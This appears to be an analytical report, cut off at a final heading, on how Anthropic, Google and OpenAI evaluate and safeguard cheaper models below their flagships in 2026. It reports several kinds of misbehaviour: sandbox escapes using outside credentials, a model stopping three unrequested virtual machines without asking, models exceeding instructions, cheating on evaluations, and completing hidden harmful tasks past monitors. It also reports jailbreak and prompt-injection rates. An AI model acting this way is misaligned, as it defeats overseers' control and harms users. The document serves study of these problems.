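Only a handful of models currently exceed the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those will probably be cheaper models sold below a flagship. A model distilled from scratch could remain exempt for longer, even if it is just as capable, because the compute used to train its teacher does not count toward the threshold.

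## 2026: how Anthropic and Google treat models below their most capable one

A developer's own policy still covers cheaper models that fall below the legal compute thresholds. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and removed the fixed intervals that had determined when a model needed full tests. In October it released Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest new model, with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse than it had thought necessary for Claude Haiku 4.5 a year earlier.

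### When a new model needs its own risk analysis

The rewritten policy relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models, the protections around them and its reasons for continuing. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers every model on public sale on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication.

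Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of a newly released model only if the model is "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks the company has already analysed in public. A model below the flagship will almost never meet that condition, so Anthropic can release it without a new risk analysis and cover it in the next Risk Report.

That report may not appear until months after the model's release. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 July with a coverage date of 1 June, and releases a small model on 2 June. The July report need not mention the model, and the next is due by 1 January, so the model could be on sale for seven months before any Risk Report covers it. In practice, Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, so customers can read test results much sooner. But the policy only mentions system cards and doesn't require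 Anthropic to publish them.

The October 2024 policy was stricter as written, because its six-month limit, since removed, could require full testing even for a model weaker than the flagship.

Anthropic doesn't define "significantly", and the standard of comparison can drift. Under version 3.4, a model becomes part of the comparison once Anthropic has analyzed it in a system card, even if that analysis mainly compared it with an older model. The 2024 policy kept the standard fixed between rounds of comprehensive tests. The regular Risk Reports limit the problem because Anthropic has to present evidence on every model in them, though it may discuss similar models as a group.

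Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons follow a different rule, which doesn't exempt a model because a stronger one exists. They depend on two capability thresholds, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use a known type of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few specialists whose knowledge a well-funded team would need to develop a new type. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters on requests and answers, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For CB-2, it plans to apply such protections to a wider range of uses.

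### What became of the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise in Version 3. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

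Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make that argument, it must match their protections before continuing.

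"Highly capable" means over the threshold for automating AI research, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls a very high bar. Neither promise would require Anthropic to withhold a Sonnet or Haiku model that was over CB-1 and had safeguards that didn't work. The 2024 policy would have required it, so the release of smaller models now depends more on Anthropic's own judgement.

In April, Anthropic added a line to the policy clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It did so in November, pausing the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. On an ordinary reading, that description does not cover cheaper models.

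Anthropic also restricted its use of marginal-risk arguments. If such an argument is a major part of a Risk Report's case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic must also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. This rule is useful for smaller models because a developer can nearly always point to a competitor that already sells something as good.

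### Opus models after Mythos

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus was Anthropic's top model line. In February, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

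Anthropic then developed the more capable Mythos models. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months. Once the Mythos models existed, Anthropic concentrated its analysis on them. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes nearly 60 pages to misalignment in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model with access to important systems does serious damage of its own accord. Those pages centre on Mythos 5 and another model, Model 2. The section on all the remaining models is about a page long.

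Anthropic did not loosen its thresholds for Opus. It treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as over CB-1. It found the model below CB-2 and below the threshold for automated research, but gave it broader biological safeguards than its predecessor, Opus 5. These safeguards also restrict research that could do good as well as harm, much as the policy plans for CB-2. Anthropic was similarly cautious with the stronger model sold as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It placed that model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" in the system card, and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

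Version 3.4 has no separate threshold for cybersecurity, so Anthropic sets cybersecurity safeguards case by case. It reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every hacking test in the card, and gave Fable 5.1 filters that block requests more readily than those on Opus 5. The gap looks smaller on another test, reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities each model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5, the second-best model, found 81.3% with its safeguards off, or about 150 fewer vulnerabilities.

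Anthropic also uses older Opus models to answer requests that Fable 5.2 blocks. Opus 4.8 answers the cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology requests. Anthropic proposed a fallback of this kind in 2024. Such a fallback makes sense if the older model is meaningfully weaker at the dangerous task and has adequate filters for what it can do.

### Claude Sonnet 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 in September as a faster, cheaper companion to Opus 5.5. In the model summaries on its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) used its findings on Opus 5.5 to rule out the higher thresholds for Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2 or the threshold for automated research, and Sonnet 5.5 was less capable on most tests, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 hadn't reached them either. In the earlier notation, this is D(Sonnet 5.5) ≤ D(Opus 5.5) < T.

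The argument is sound in form, but "most tests" allows for exceptions. The two models also scored close together on an index that combines many tests, with 167.93 for Sonnet 5.5 and 169.12 for Opus 5.5. Because the gap is so small, the conclusion about Sonnet 5.5 is about as secure as the finding for Opus 5.5.

Anthropic couldn't use the same argument for CB-1, since it was already treating Opus 5.5 as over that threshold. It ran three automated tests, on which Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 and at least as high as the older Sonnet 5. It then treated Sonnet 5.5 as over CB-1 too. A developer ought to handle Cedar, the model whose stronger relative was over the threshold, in the same way.

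Even so, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 lighter biological safeguards than Opus 5.5. It reused those from Opus 5 because it estimated that Sonnet 5.5 was no better than Opus 5 at helping to develop new weapons, and well below Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 had struggled with long, open-ended research tasks. The case for lighter safeguards therefore depends on a judgement about one field, since Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were only 1.19 points apart in general ability.

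Anthropic assessed misalignment separately, with tests of whether Sonnet 5.5 could carry out a harmful task alongside its assigned work without an automated monitor catching it. The model almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. When the monitor couldn't, the model succeeded less often than Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 but more often than Sonnet 5.

However, a weaker model doesn't necessarily behave better. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), and most of the tasks could be solved only by getting out of it. According to Help Net Security, Sonnet 5.5 used files or credentials placed outside the sandbox in 5.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. These rates seem to depend more on how Anthropic trained each model than on how capable it was.

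### Claude Haiku 5.5

Anthropic treated Claude Haiku 5.5 as over the CB-1 threshold and gave it the same biological and chemical safeguards as Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. On four automated tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, but lower than Opus 5.

Anthropic ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 in this area, as it had with Haiku 4.5, because the model was not at the frontier. This shortcut is easier to defend than the earlier one because a trial with human novices would mainly show whether Haiku 5.5 was over CB-1, which Anthropic had already assumed. If that assumption was wrong, the filters blocked honest customers' requests unnecessarily.

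Anthropic reasoned that Haiku 5.5 had not reached the CB-2 threshold because it was less capable than Opus 5 and much less capable than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, none of which had reached it. The one exception was that Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic answered that Haiku 5.5 struggled to use those predictions to design new sequences. That is a fair reply if a weapon-maker needs one model to do both, but less so if they can get the predictions from Haiku 5.5 and do the design work elsewhere.

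The Haiku 5.5 summary is also hard to reconcile with the one for Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 at or below Opus 5 in developing new weapons. But it rated Haiku 5.5 "below" Opus 5 and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. The wording may be loose, and the Haiku passage concerns only biological weapons. The order still matters because Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same safeguards as Opus 5 on the grounds that Sonnet 5.5 was no more capable in this field.

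| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Treated as over | Treated as over; close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests | Treated as over; below Opus 5 on four automated tests |
| New weapons (CB-2) | Below | Below, by comparison with Opus 5.5 | Below, by comparison with four stronger models |
| Automated AI research | Below | Below, by comparison with Opus 5.5 | Below, by comparison with Opus 5.5 |
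| Biological safeguards | Broader than those of Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5 | Same as Opus 5 |

Haiku 5.5 was not noticeably more likely to help with misuse than the larger models. It refused 84.3% of harmful requests for code, against 81.0% for Opus 5.5, and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones. On one of the hidden-task tests, it succeeded 6% of the time when the monitor couldn't read its reasoning, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributed the lower rate partly to Haiku often declining to try.

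Haiku 5.5 was worse than Opus 5.5 at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5, compared with 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 83.2% for Haiku 4.5. But the rate for Haiku 5.5 rose to 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen, and Anthropic markets this model for browser use. The smaller model therefore exposes its customers to a greater risk of prompt injection, which a comparison of general capability would not reveal.

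### If the stronger model has crossed the threshold

Anthropic's conclusions about automated AI research depend on Opus 5.5 being below the threshold. Under Version 3.4, the models cross it if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration is likely.

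"Dramatically" here means double the earlier rate, which is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, it grows by two years' worth in one year, or a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

In November there were signs that Anthropic might have reached this point. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, largely because of AI. This doesn't settle the matter, because the policy uses a different baseline. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a claim that Anthropic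 changed its share prospectus from "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated research to "has met". This is weak evidence, because the article is AI-written and second-hand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also disputes how Anthropic handled the question in its latest system card.

If Opus 5.5 turned out to be over the threshold, Anthropic would lose its basis for ruling out that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 are over it too. Haiku 5.5 would be easy to rule out again, because Anthropic found it much less capable than Opus 5.5 at this work, but Sonnet 5.5 would need its own tests. Anthropic could also cross the threshold through its overall pace of progress, in which case it would be unclear what it means for a single model to be above or below the threshold.

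The cost condition could also put a cheaper model above the threshold while the flagship is below it. This would happen if the flagship could do all of the company's research at eight times the cost of the human staff, and the cheaper model could do it at twice the cost. Anthropic probably doesn't have this problem with its current models, since it judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers in ability. A developer that relies on the comparison still has to check whether its flagship is below the threshold because of ability or only because of cost.

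### Google's Flash models

Google's Gemini Flash models are cheaper and faster than its Pro line. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro but kept improving Flash, up to version 3.8, which makes it harder to justify carrying a rule-out over from Pro to Flash.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the last Pro model scored 50. Flash models scoring 44 and 49 could inherit its rule-out, but a Flash model scoring 54 could not, even though it is also below the threshold. Google would have to test that model directly or compare it with a stronger model it had tested but never released. The unreleased model's test results would be just as valid, but outsiders would have more trouble checking them because they couldn't use the model.

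Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks, ending with Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Google claims that Neon ranks first on an index of coding agents, but calls Carbon its most capable reasoning model. If both claims are right, it isn't safe to assume that Carbon's cybersecurity results also apply to Neon, because coding skill matters a great deal in cybersecurity.

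### Progress since the last test, or distance from the best model

The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework called for new tests after a set amount of progress, whereas Anthropic's current rule compares a new model with the best ones already analysed. A line of smaller models that improves steadily but stays behind the flagship will eventually trigger a rule like Google's, but may never trigger Anthropic's.

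Anthropic gave up its original three-month testing interval because staff were hurrying to repeat evaluations instead of improving them. This is the best objection to frequent tests at fixed intervals, but it is weaker for automated tests, which Anthropic now runs even on Haiku. A developer could repeat automated tests often and save trials with human experts for models that might be near a threshold.

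The objection to Anthropic's rule is that the company decides both what "significantly" means and whether a model meets it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly complains that outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's pauses, which last until the company is satisfied. Anthropic can reply that it tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, published the findings and gave both models safeguards for CB-1. That is a good answer for those two models, but Anthropic did more than its policy requires. A less careful company could adopt the same rule, release a model just behind its flagship with no published tests, and wait up to seven months to report on it.

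## May to August 2026: OpenAI's cheaper models reach the High threshold

Five months before Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 5.5 strict biological safeguards, OpenAI made a similar decision about its own fast models. Between May and August 2026, it treated GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI still had to decide how much to test each model separately and whether the cheapest one needed all of the flagship's protections.

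### GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI's Instant models answer quickly because they do little reasoning first. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 5 May, describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the first Instant model that OpenAI treated as High in either field.

For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which it already treated as High. It tested Instant at a higher reasoning effort than customers would get, and the two models' scores closely matched. In 13 simulated attacks on computer networks, GPT-5.5 Instant succeeded in 10, GPT-5.4 Thinking in 9 and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 12. If GPT-5.4 Thinking meets the High threshold and Instant is at least as capable, then Instant meets it too. A comparison can therefore place a model above a threshold as well as below it.

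The biological results were more mixed. GPT-5.5 Instant beat the median expert on virology questions. It also narrowly passed the expert score on a test of tacit knowledge, which people usually have to learn by working in a laboratory, but only if OpenAI counted refusals as correct. It scored below the experts on two tests of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, probably as a precaution.

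The rating mattered because the model was poor at refusing dangerous biological requests. OpenAI measured how often three models handled a set of deliberately hard prompts safely, first alone and then with the automated monitors that a High rating brings:

| Hard biological prompts handled safely | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 89.4% | 81.3% | 48.1% |
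| Model with monitors | 97.4% | 94.9% | 92.3% |

On these figures, the monitors stopped about 85% of GPT-5.5 Instant's unsafe answers. If OpenAI had placed the model below High and left the monitors off, it would have been much easier to misuse than the more capable GPT-5.5 Thinking. The weakness was specific to biology, since GPT-5.5 Instant did better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on both sets of cybersecurity prompts.

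OpenAI did not run its AI self-improvement tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, because the model scored lower than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general tests. In July, OpenAI relied more on this kind of shortcut.

### Sol, Terra and Luna

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced the next model family on 26 June. Sol, the flagship, cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Terra cost half as much. Luna, the fastest and cheapest, cost $1 for input and $6 for output.

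At first OpenAI offered the models only to a small group of partners, at the request of the US government. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the restriction covered all three models. So for about two weeks Luna was restricted just as Sol was, though its price was a fifth of Sol's. OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says this was the first time smaller and faster members of a model family had received a High rating. That seems to conflict with the High rating GPT-5.5 Instant received two months earlier. Perhaps OpenAI considered Instant a faster version of GPT-5.5 rather than a smaller model.

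Since Sol was itself High, it could not provide a rule-out for Terra and Luna at that level. OpenAI tested all three for biological ability and compared the results with what it calls indicative thresholds, mostly set at the score of a scientist near the top fifth of the experts it tested:

| Biological test | Indicative threshold | Highest score of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | Sol, 55.5% |
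| Fixing published laboratory procedures | 54% | Sol, 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Terra, 84.1% |
| Fixing unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Sol, 48.0% |

The models passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI called the High rating precautionary and said that trials with people working in a laboratory might change it.

OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. It chose challenges that an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, rarely solved. Sol scored 96.7%. Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. All three exceeded the threshold for High.

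### Carrying Sol's rule-out over to Terra and Luna

OpenAI also had to decide whether any of the models was Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can use previously unknown flaws to develop working attacks of every severity on many well-defended systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

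OpenAI used VulnLMP to test whether Sol reached the Critical threshold. In this internal exercise, the model searches for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers. Sol ran research campaigns lasting several days. It found credible flaws and turned some into partial means of controlling the software, but it never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical. It applied that conclusion to Terra and Luna because they were smaller and scored lower on proxy tests such as the capture-the-flag set.

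In the earlier notation, with T as the Critical threshold and P as a model's score on a proxy test, the argument needs three premises:

1. Sol is below Critical: D(Sol) < T.
2. Terra and Luna score lower than Sol on the proxy: P(Terra) < P(Sol) and P(Luna) < P(Sol).
3. A model that scores lower on the proxy also has less of the ability that Critical describes.

If all three are true, Terra and Luna are below Critical. OpenAI gives evidence for the first two and leaves the third unstated.

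The evidence that Sol is below Critical is fairly good, but it shows only that Sol failed under particular test conditions. OpenAI acknowledged that more computing time, further training or different tools might reveal greater capability. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, gave Sol 197 challenges involving unknown flaws in current products. Sol solved 19 of them, some affecting widely used systems, but none of the nine hardest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The simulated network was smaller and simpler than a real company's. On these results, Sol is dangerous to poorly defended targets but does not meet the Critical definition.

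The proxy scores leave little doubt about the models' order. Sol's 96.7% is so close to the maximum that the test may understate its lead, but this doesn't affect the order. OpenAI saw a similar order on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can turn 869 known software flaws into working attacks. Luna performed about as well as GPT-5.4 there and Terra about as well as GPT-5.5, with Sol ahead of both.

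The third premise needs the most support. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warned that capture-the-flag challenges test isolated skills along routes laid out in advance, and don't measure whether a model can run a realistic campaign. The Critical threshold is largely about the ability to run such a campaign. GPT-5.5 Instant beat GPT-5.4 Thinking on capture-the-flag challenges, but it failed one of the simpler network attacks that GPT-5.4 Thinking completed, and OpenAI said that it did poorly on long tasks.

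Terra scored 84.1% on tacit knowledge in biology, the highest of the three models, which is a reason not to assume that the largest model is best at everything. But the lead may not mean much. The test has only 60 questions, OpenAI suspects that recent models are too close to its ceiling for small differences to matter, and GPT-5.5 scored higher still. OpenAI also counts refusals as correct answers on this test, so a model can gain points by refusing more often. A lead in laboratory knowledge is also weak evidence of hacking ability, and Sol came first in every hacking ranking OpenAI reported.

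The conclusion about Terra and Luna is probably right. Exploiting well-defended software requires the skills that the proxy tests measure, though it requires others too. Sol got stuck where it most needed good judgement about which flaws to pursue, and a smaller model from the same family is unlikely to have better judgement. The conclusion is more certain for Luna than for Terra because Luna was further behind. OpenAI could have checked Terra by running VulnLMP on it once, which would have taken a few days of computing.

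### Safeguards that differ by model

OpenAI gave all three models the same basic protections. It trained them to refuse prohibited requests, and it can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of dangerous use. Vetted researchers and security staff can get access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI also monitors conversations with a fast classifier that flags those about biology or cybersecurity. A separate reasoning model then checks whether an answer is dangerous enough to block.

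Sol and Terra have additional protection from activation classifiers, which monitor signals inside the model while it writes an answer. If the signals suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer, runs another check on the content, and then either blocks the answer or resumes it. These signals differ between models, so OpenAI has to train a classifier for each one.

The same technique also helps decide which conversations go to the reasoning model. Either an activation classifier or the older type of classifier can send it a conversation with Sol or Terra, but only the older type can send it one with Luna. If each type missed 10% of dangerous conversations, Luna's system would miss 10%, while Sol's would miss between 1% (if the two types' mistakes were unrelated) and 10% (if they always missed the same conversations).

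OpenAI matched the protections to each model's ability, and Luna's lower ability is a reason to give it fewer. But the published figures don't show how much protection Luna loses, because OpenAI reports results only for the whole monitoring system. It says the system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biological cases in a difficult test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Under the EU's comparable test for models that are "similarly safe or safer", OpenAI would have to consider this difference in safeguards as well as Luna's lower scores.

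Luna's own training to refuse was about as good as Sol's. The table combines results from OpenAI on biology, prompt injection and care with a user's files:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological requests handled safely | 95.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| Dual-use biological requests handled safely | 92.6% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless biological requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
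| Prompt injection resisted, connected services | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Prompt injection resisted, search and software functions | Not given | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% |
| Avoided overwriting a user's changes | 88% | 83% | 81% | 73% |
| Completed the task without overwriting them | 44% | 44% | 37% | 32% |

(A dual-use request is one that could serve either legitimate research or a weapon.)

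Model size predicted most of these results poorly. Terra resisted prompt injection best, failing about half as often as Luna in searches and software functions. Sol handled dual-use biological requests slightly worse than Luna. The models ranked in order of ability only on tests of how carefully they handled files. The whole family refused far fewer harmless biological requests than GPT-5.5, which benefits scientists, but gave slightly more unsafe answers to severe requests.

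OpenAI said that Sol's cybersecurity protections blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. It let users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. As with Anthropic's similar arrangement for Fable 5.2, this safeguard works only if the weaker model can't give an attacker the help that Sol's protections blocked.

### Tests reported for Sol alone

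OpenAI published capability and refusal scores for Terra and Luna, which is much more than it did for GPT-4.1 in 2025. The most demanding work still concentrated on Sol. Every outside evaluation of capability or behaviour in the card concerned the flagship:

| Evaluator | Subject | Finding about Sol |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Biology | Record scores on several expert tests; could substantially help some people, with limits to its judgement |
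| Irregular | Hacking | As good as GPT-5.5 or slightly better; still limited against well-defended targets |
| AISI | Hacking | Stronger than GPT-5.5 |
| METR | AI research | Would not fully automate it; frequent cheating made one main measurement unreliable |
| AISI | Sabotage of safety research | No confirmed case when nothing prompted it |
| AISI | Monitoring | Easier to monitor through its reasoning than through its actions alone |
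| Apollo Research | Deception | No evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in earlier models |

Internally, OpenAI ran the VulnLMP test only on Sol. It also used only Sol when simulating a release by replaying past conversations with the new model, and when studying how well a monitor could detect bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning.

As with Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model's results are a weaker guide to a smaller model's behaviour than to its dangerous abilities. OpenAI found that Sol went beyond its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 when writing software. In one case, a user asked it to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and stopped the work running on them. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence was part of the cause. Terra and Luna might be more or less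 persistent than Sol, and we can't tell which from Sol's results.

In one test that included Terra, Sol was somewhat better than earlier models at following instructions about how to write out its reasoning, but Terra was not. OpenAI regards improvement in this skill as an early warning, because a model that controls its reasoning might learn to hide it. The smaller model was therefore safer in this respect, although the smaller models did worse in the tests of overwriting files.

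OpenAI reports a jailbreak experiment on Sol but not on Luna, which lacks one of Sol's layers of protection. Jailbreaks are ways of phrasing requests that get around safeguards, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to look for ones that work on many different requests. With blocking switched off, the best one it found let Sol complete 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks, almost the same as Sol's normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak initially succeeded in 10% of tasks, and OpenAI's fixes brought that to zero.

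### The August update and free users

On 6 August OpenAI changed the models in ChatGPT again, replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) is the system card for the update. The July versions stayed in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new Sol, with a slider to set how much effort it puts into an answer.

Free users and subscribers to the cheap Go plan got a new default model for everyday conversations. OpenAI doesn't name it in the card, but it was almost certainly Luna, the only other model in the update. The cheapest model in the family, which has the same High ratings as the flagship, therefore became the one people could use without paying.

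OpenAI tested the two models' dangerous abilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper limit on what they could do. It measured everyday safety, such as responses to people in distress, at the lowest effort, because most conversations take place there. Both choices make sense, since attackers will look for the strongest setting and ordinary users probably won't change theirs.

The results are harder to combine, and they don't show how often Sol gives an unsafe answer at high effort, when its answers would be most useful to an attacker. Plus subscribers can select a higher effort setting. The low-effort tests found one problem. In simulated conversations about self-harm, Sol followed OpenAI's rules in 90.1% of cases and Luna in 91.1%, down from 96.7% for the latest GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses when it tried Sol with real users and said it would keep investigating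 the difference.

OpenAI rated Luna High in cybersecurity and gave free users the stronger safeguards, although by its own standard it could have rated the model lower. In May, it had written that a model must excel on all three of its cybersecurity tests to count as High, and that even this might not be enough. Luna passed the threshold on capture-the-flag challenges but not on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications. On the third test, it succeeded in 8 of 13 simulated network attacks, or 61.5%, while Sol succeeded in 10 of 12, or 83.3%.

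For the Critical level, OpenAI used another comparison. It ruled out Critical cybersecurity ability in both August models because their measured abilities were similar to those of the July versions. Since July Luna had inherited its own rule-out from July Sol, the argument for the new Luna has three steps:

D(Luna, August) ≈ D(Luna, July) ≤ D(Sol, July) < T

"Similar" could include a small increase, but that would still leave Luna well behind Sol. In the August network attacks, Luna failed everything that Sol failed, and three more. The word is less reassuring about Sol, because there is no stronger model to provide the same margin. August Sol scored 97.06% on the capture-the-flag challenges, against 96.7% in July, but the test can't show much improvement when scores are already near the maximum. OpenAI lists VulnLMP among its tests in the August card but doesn't report a new result.

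OpenAI seems to have extended a biological rule-out from Sol to Luna in the same way. It concluded that neither August model was Critical in biology, but published scores on the relevant design tests only for Sol. Sol scored 5.27% on predicting which proteins will bind, against a threshold of 30%, and 12.55% on designing DNA sequences, against a threshold of 90%. To reach the thresholds, Luna would need more than five times Sol's score on the first test and more than seven times its score on the second. Luna occasionally outscores Sol, as it did on the August test of tacit knowledge, but that makes no difference when the gaps are this large.

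OpenAI skipped the third design test because a majority of the three decides the outcome, and two results were already below their thresholds. It also skipped the self-improvement tests because Sol had changed little on general measures. Skipping these tests is reasonable for one update. But if OpenAI keeps comparing each version only with the last, it could miss a gradual rise in capability, as in the earlier example of five small updates.

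### Broad access and its critics

OpenAI argued that wide release would improve security. Its tests suggested the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in complete attacks. Defenders who got the models early could therefore repair their systems before attackers caught up, though OpenAI expected this advantage to shrink as models improved. It agreed to the government's restricted preview as a temporary step, but said such a process should not become the norm because it kept the best tools from network defenders.

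In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the preview version of the card, Zvi Mowshowitz largely accepted this argument. He thought OpenAI could release the whole family without delay, and was most confident about Terra and Luna. The proxy scores support his view on cybersecurity. Attackers could already use GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so Terra and Luna mainly offered them a lower price and added little new ability.

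Mowshowitz was less satisfied with OpenAI's treatment of Sol. He suspected that the threshold for Critical was somewhat too high, and thought Anthropic's stronger Mythos model would probably cross it. He also disagreed that Sol rarely exceeded its instructions. He put the rate of serious cases at about 1 in 400 coding tasks, and pointed out that people increasingly leave such work unsupervised. He thought the monitoring of cybersecurity requests was far from perfect but still useful as a second layer behind the model's own refusals.

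AISI's tests of the safeguards are more concerning. In every round, AISI found jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked across many cybersecurity requests. Some let the model carry out long hacking tasks. AISI had information about the safeguards that a real attacker would lack, and OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak before launch. But AISI expected that more jailbreaks would be found with further testing.

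The case for broad access depends on those safeguards hindering attackers more than defenders. OpenAI designed them partly to stop people with moderate skill and little money from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets. These attackers don't need a model that can break into a hardened browser, and they would have good reason to choose the cheapest one that works. OpenAI's decision to give Luna fewer protections than Sol needs more evidence about this threat than the company has published.

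## September 2026 onwards: GPT-6.1 Sol released, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

In August 2026, OpenAI could still rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in its cheaper models by comparing them with a flagship below the Critical threshold. In September, it released a flagship above that threshold. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI withheld an improved version of that flagship because the model overstepped its instructions. The next day, the company began selling a cheaper model.

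| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at Critical in cybersecurity |
| 22 September | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both rated High |
| 28 September | Dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Released GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 26 October | Published the safety report for GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model rated Critical |
| 17 November | Published a joint system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

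### A flagship over the Critical threshold

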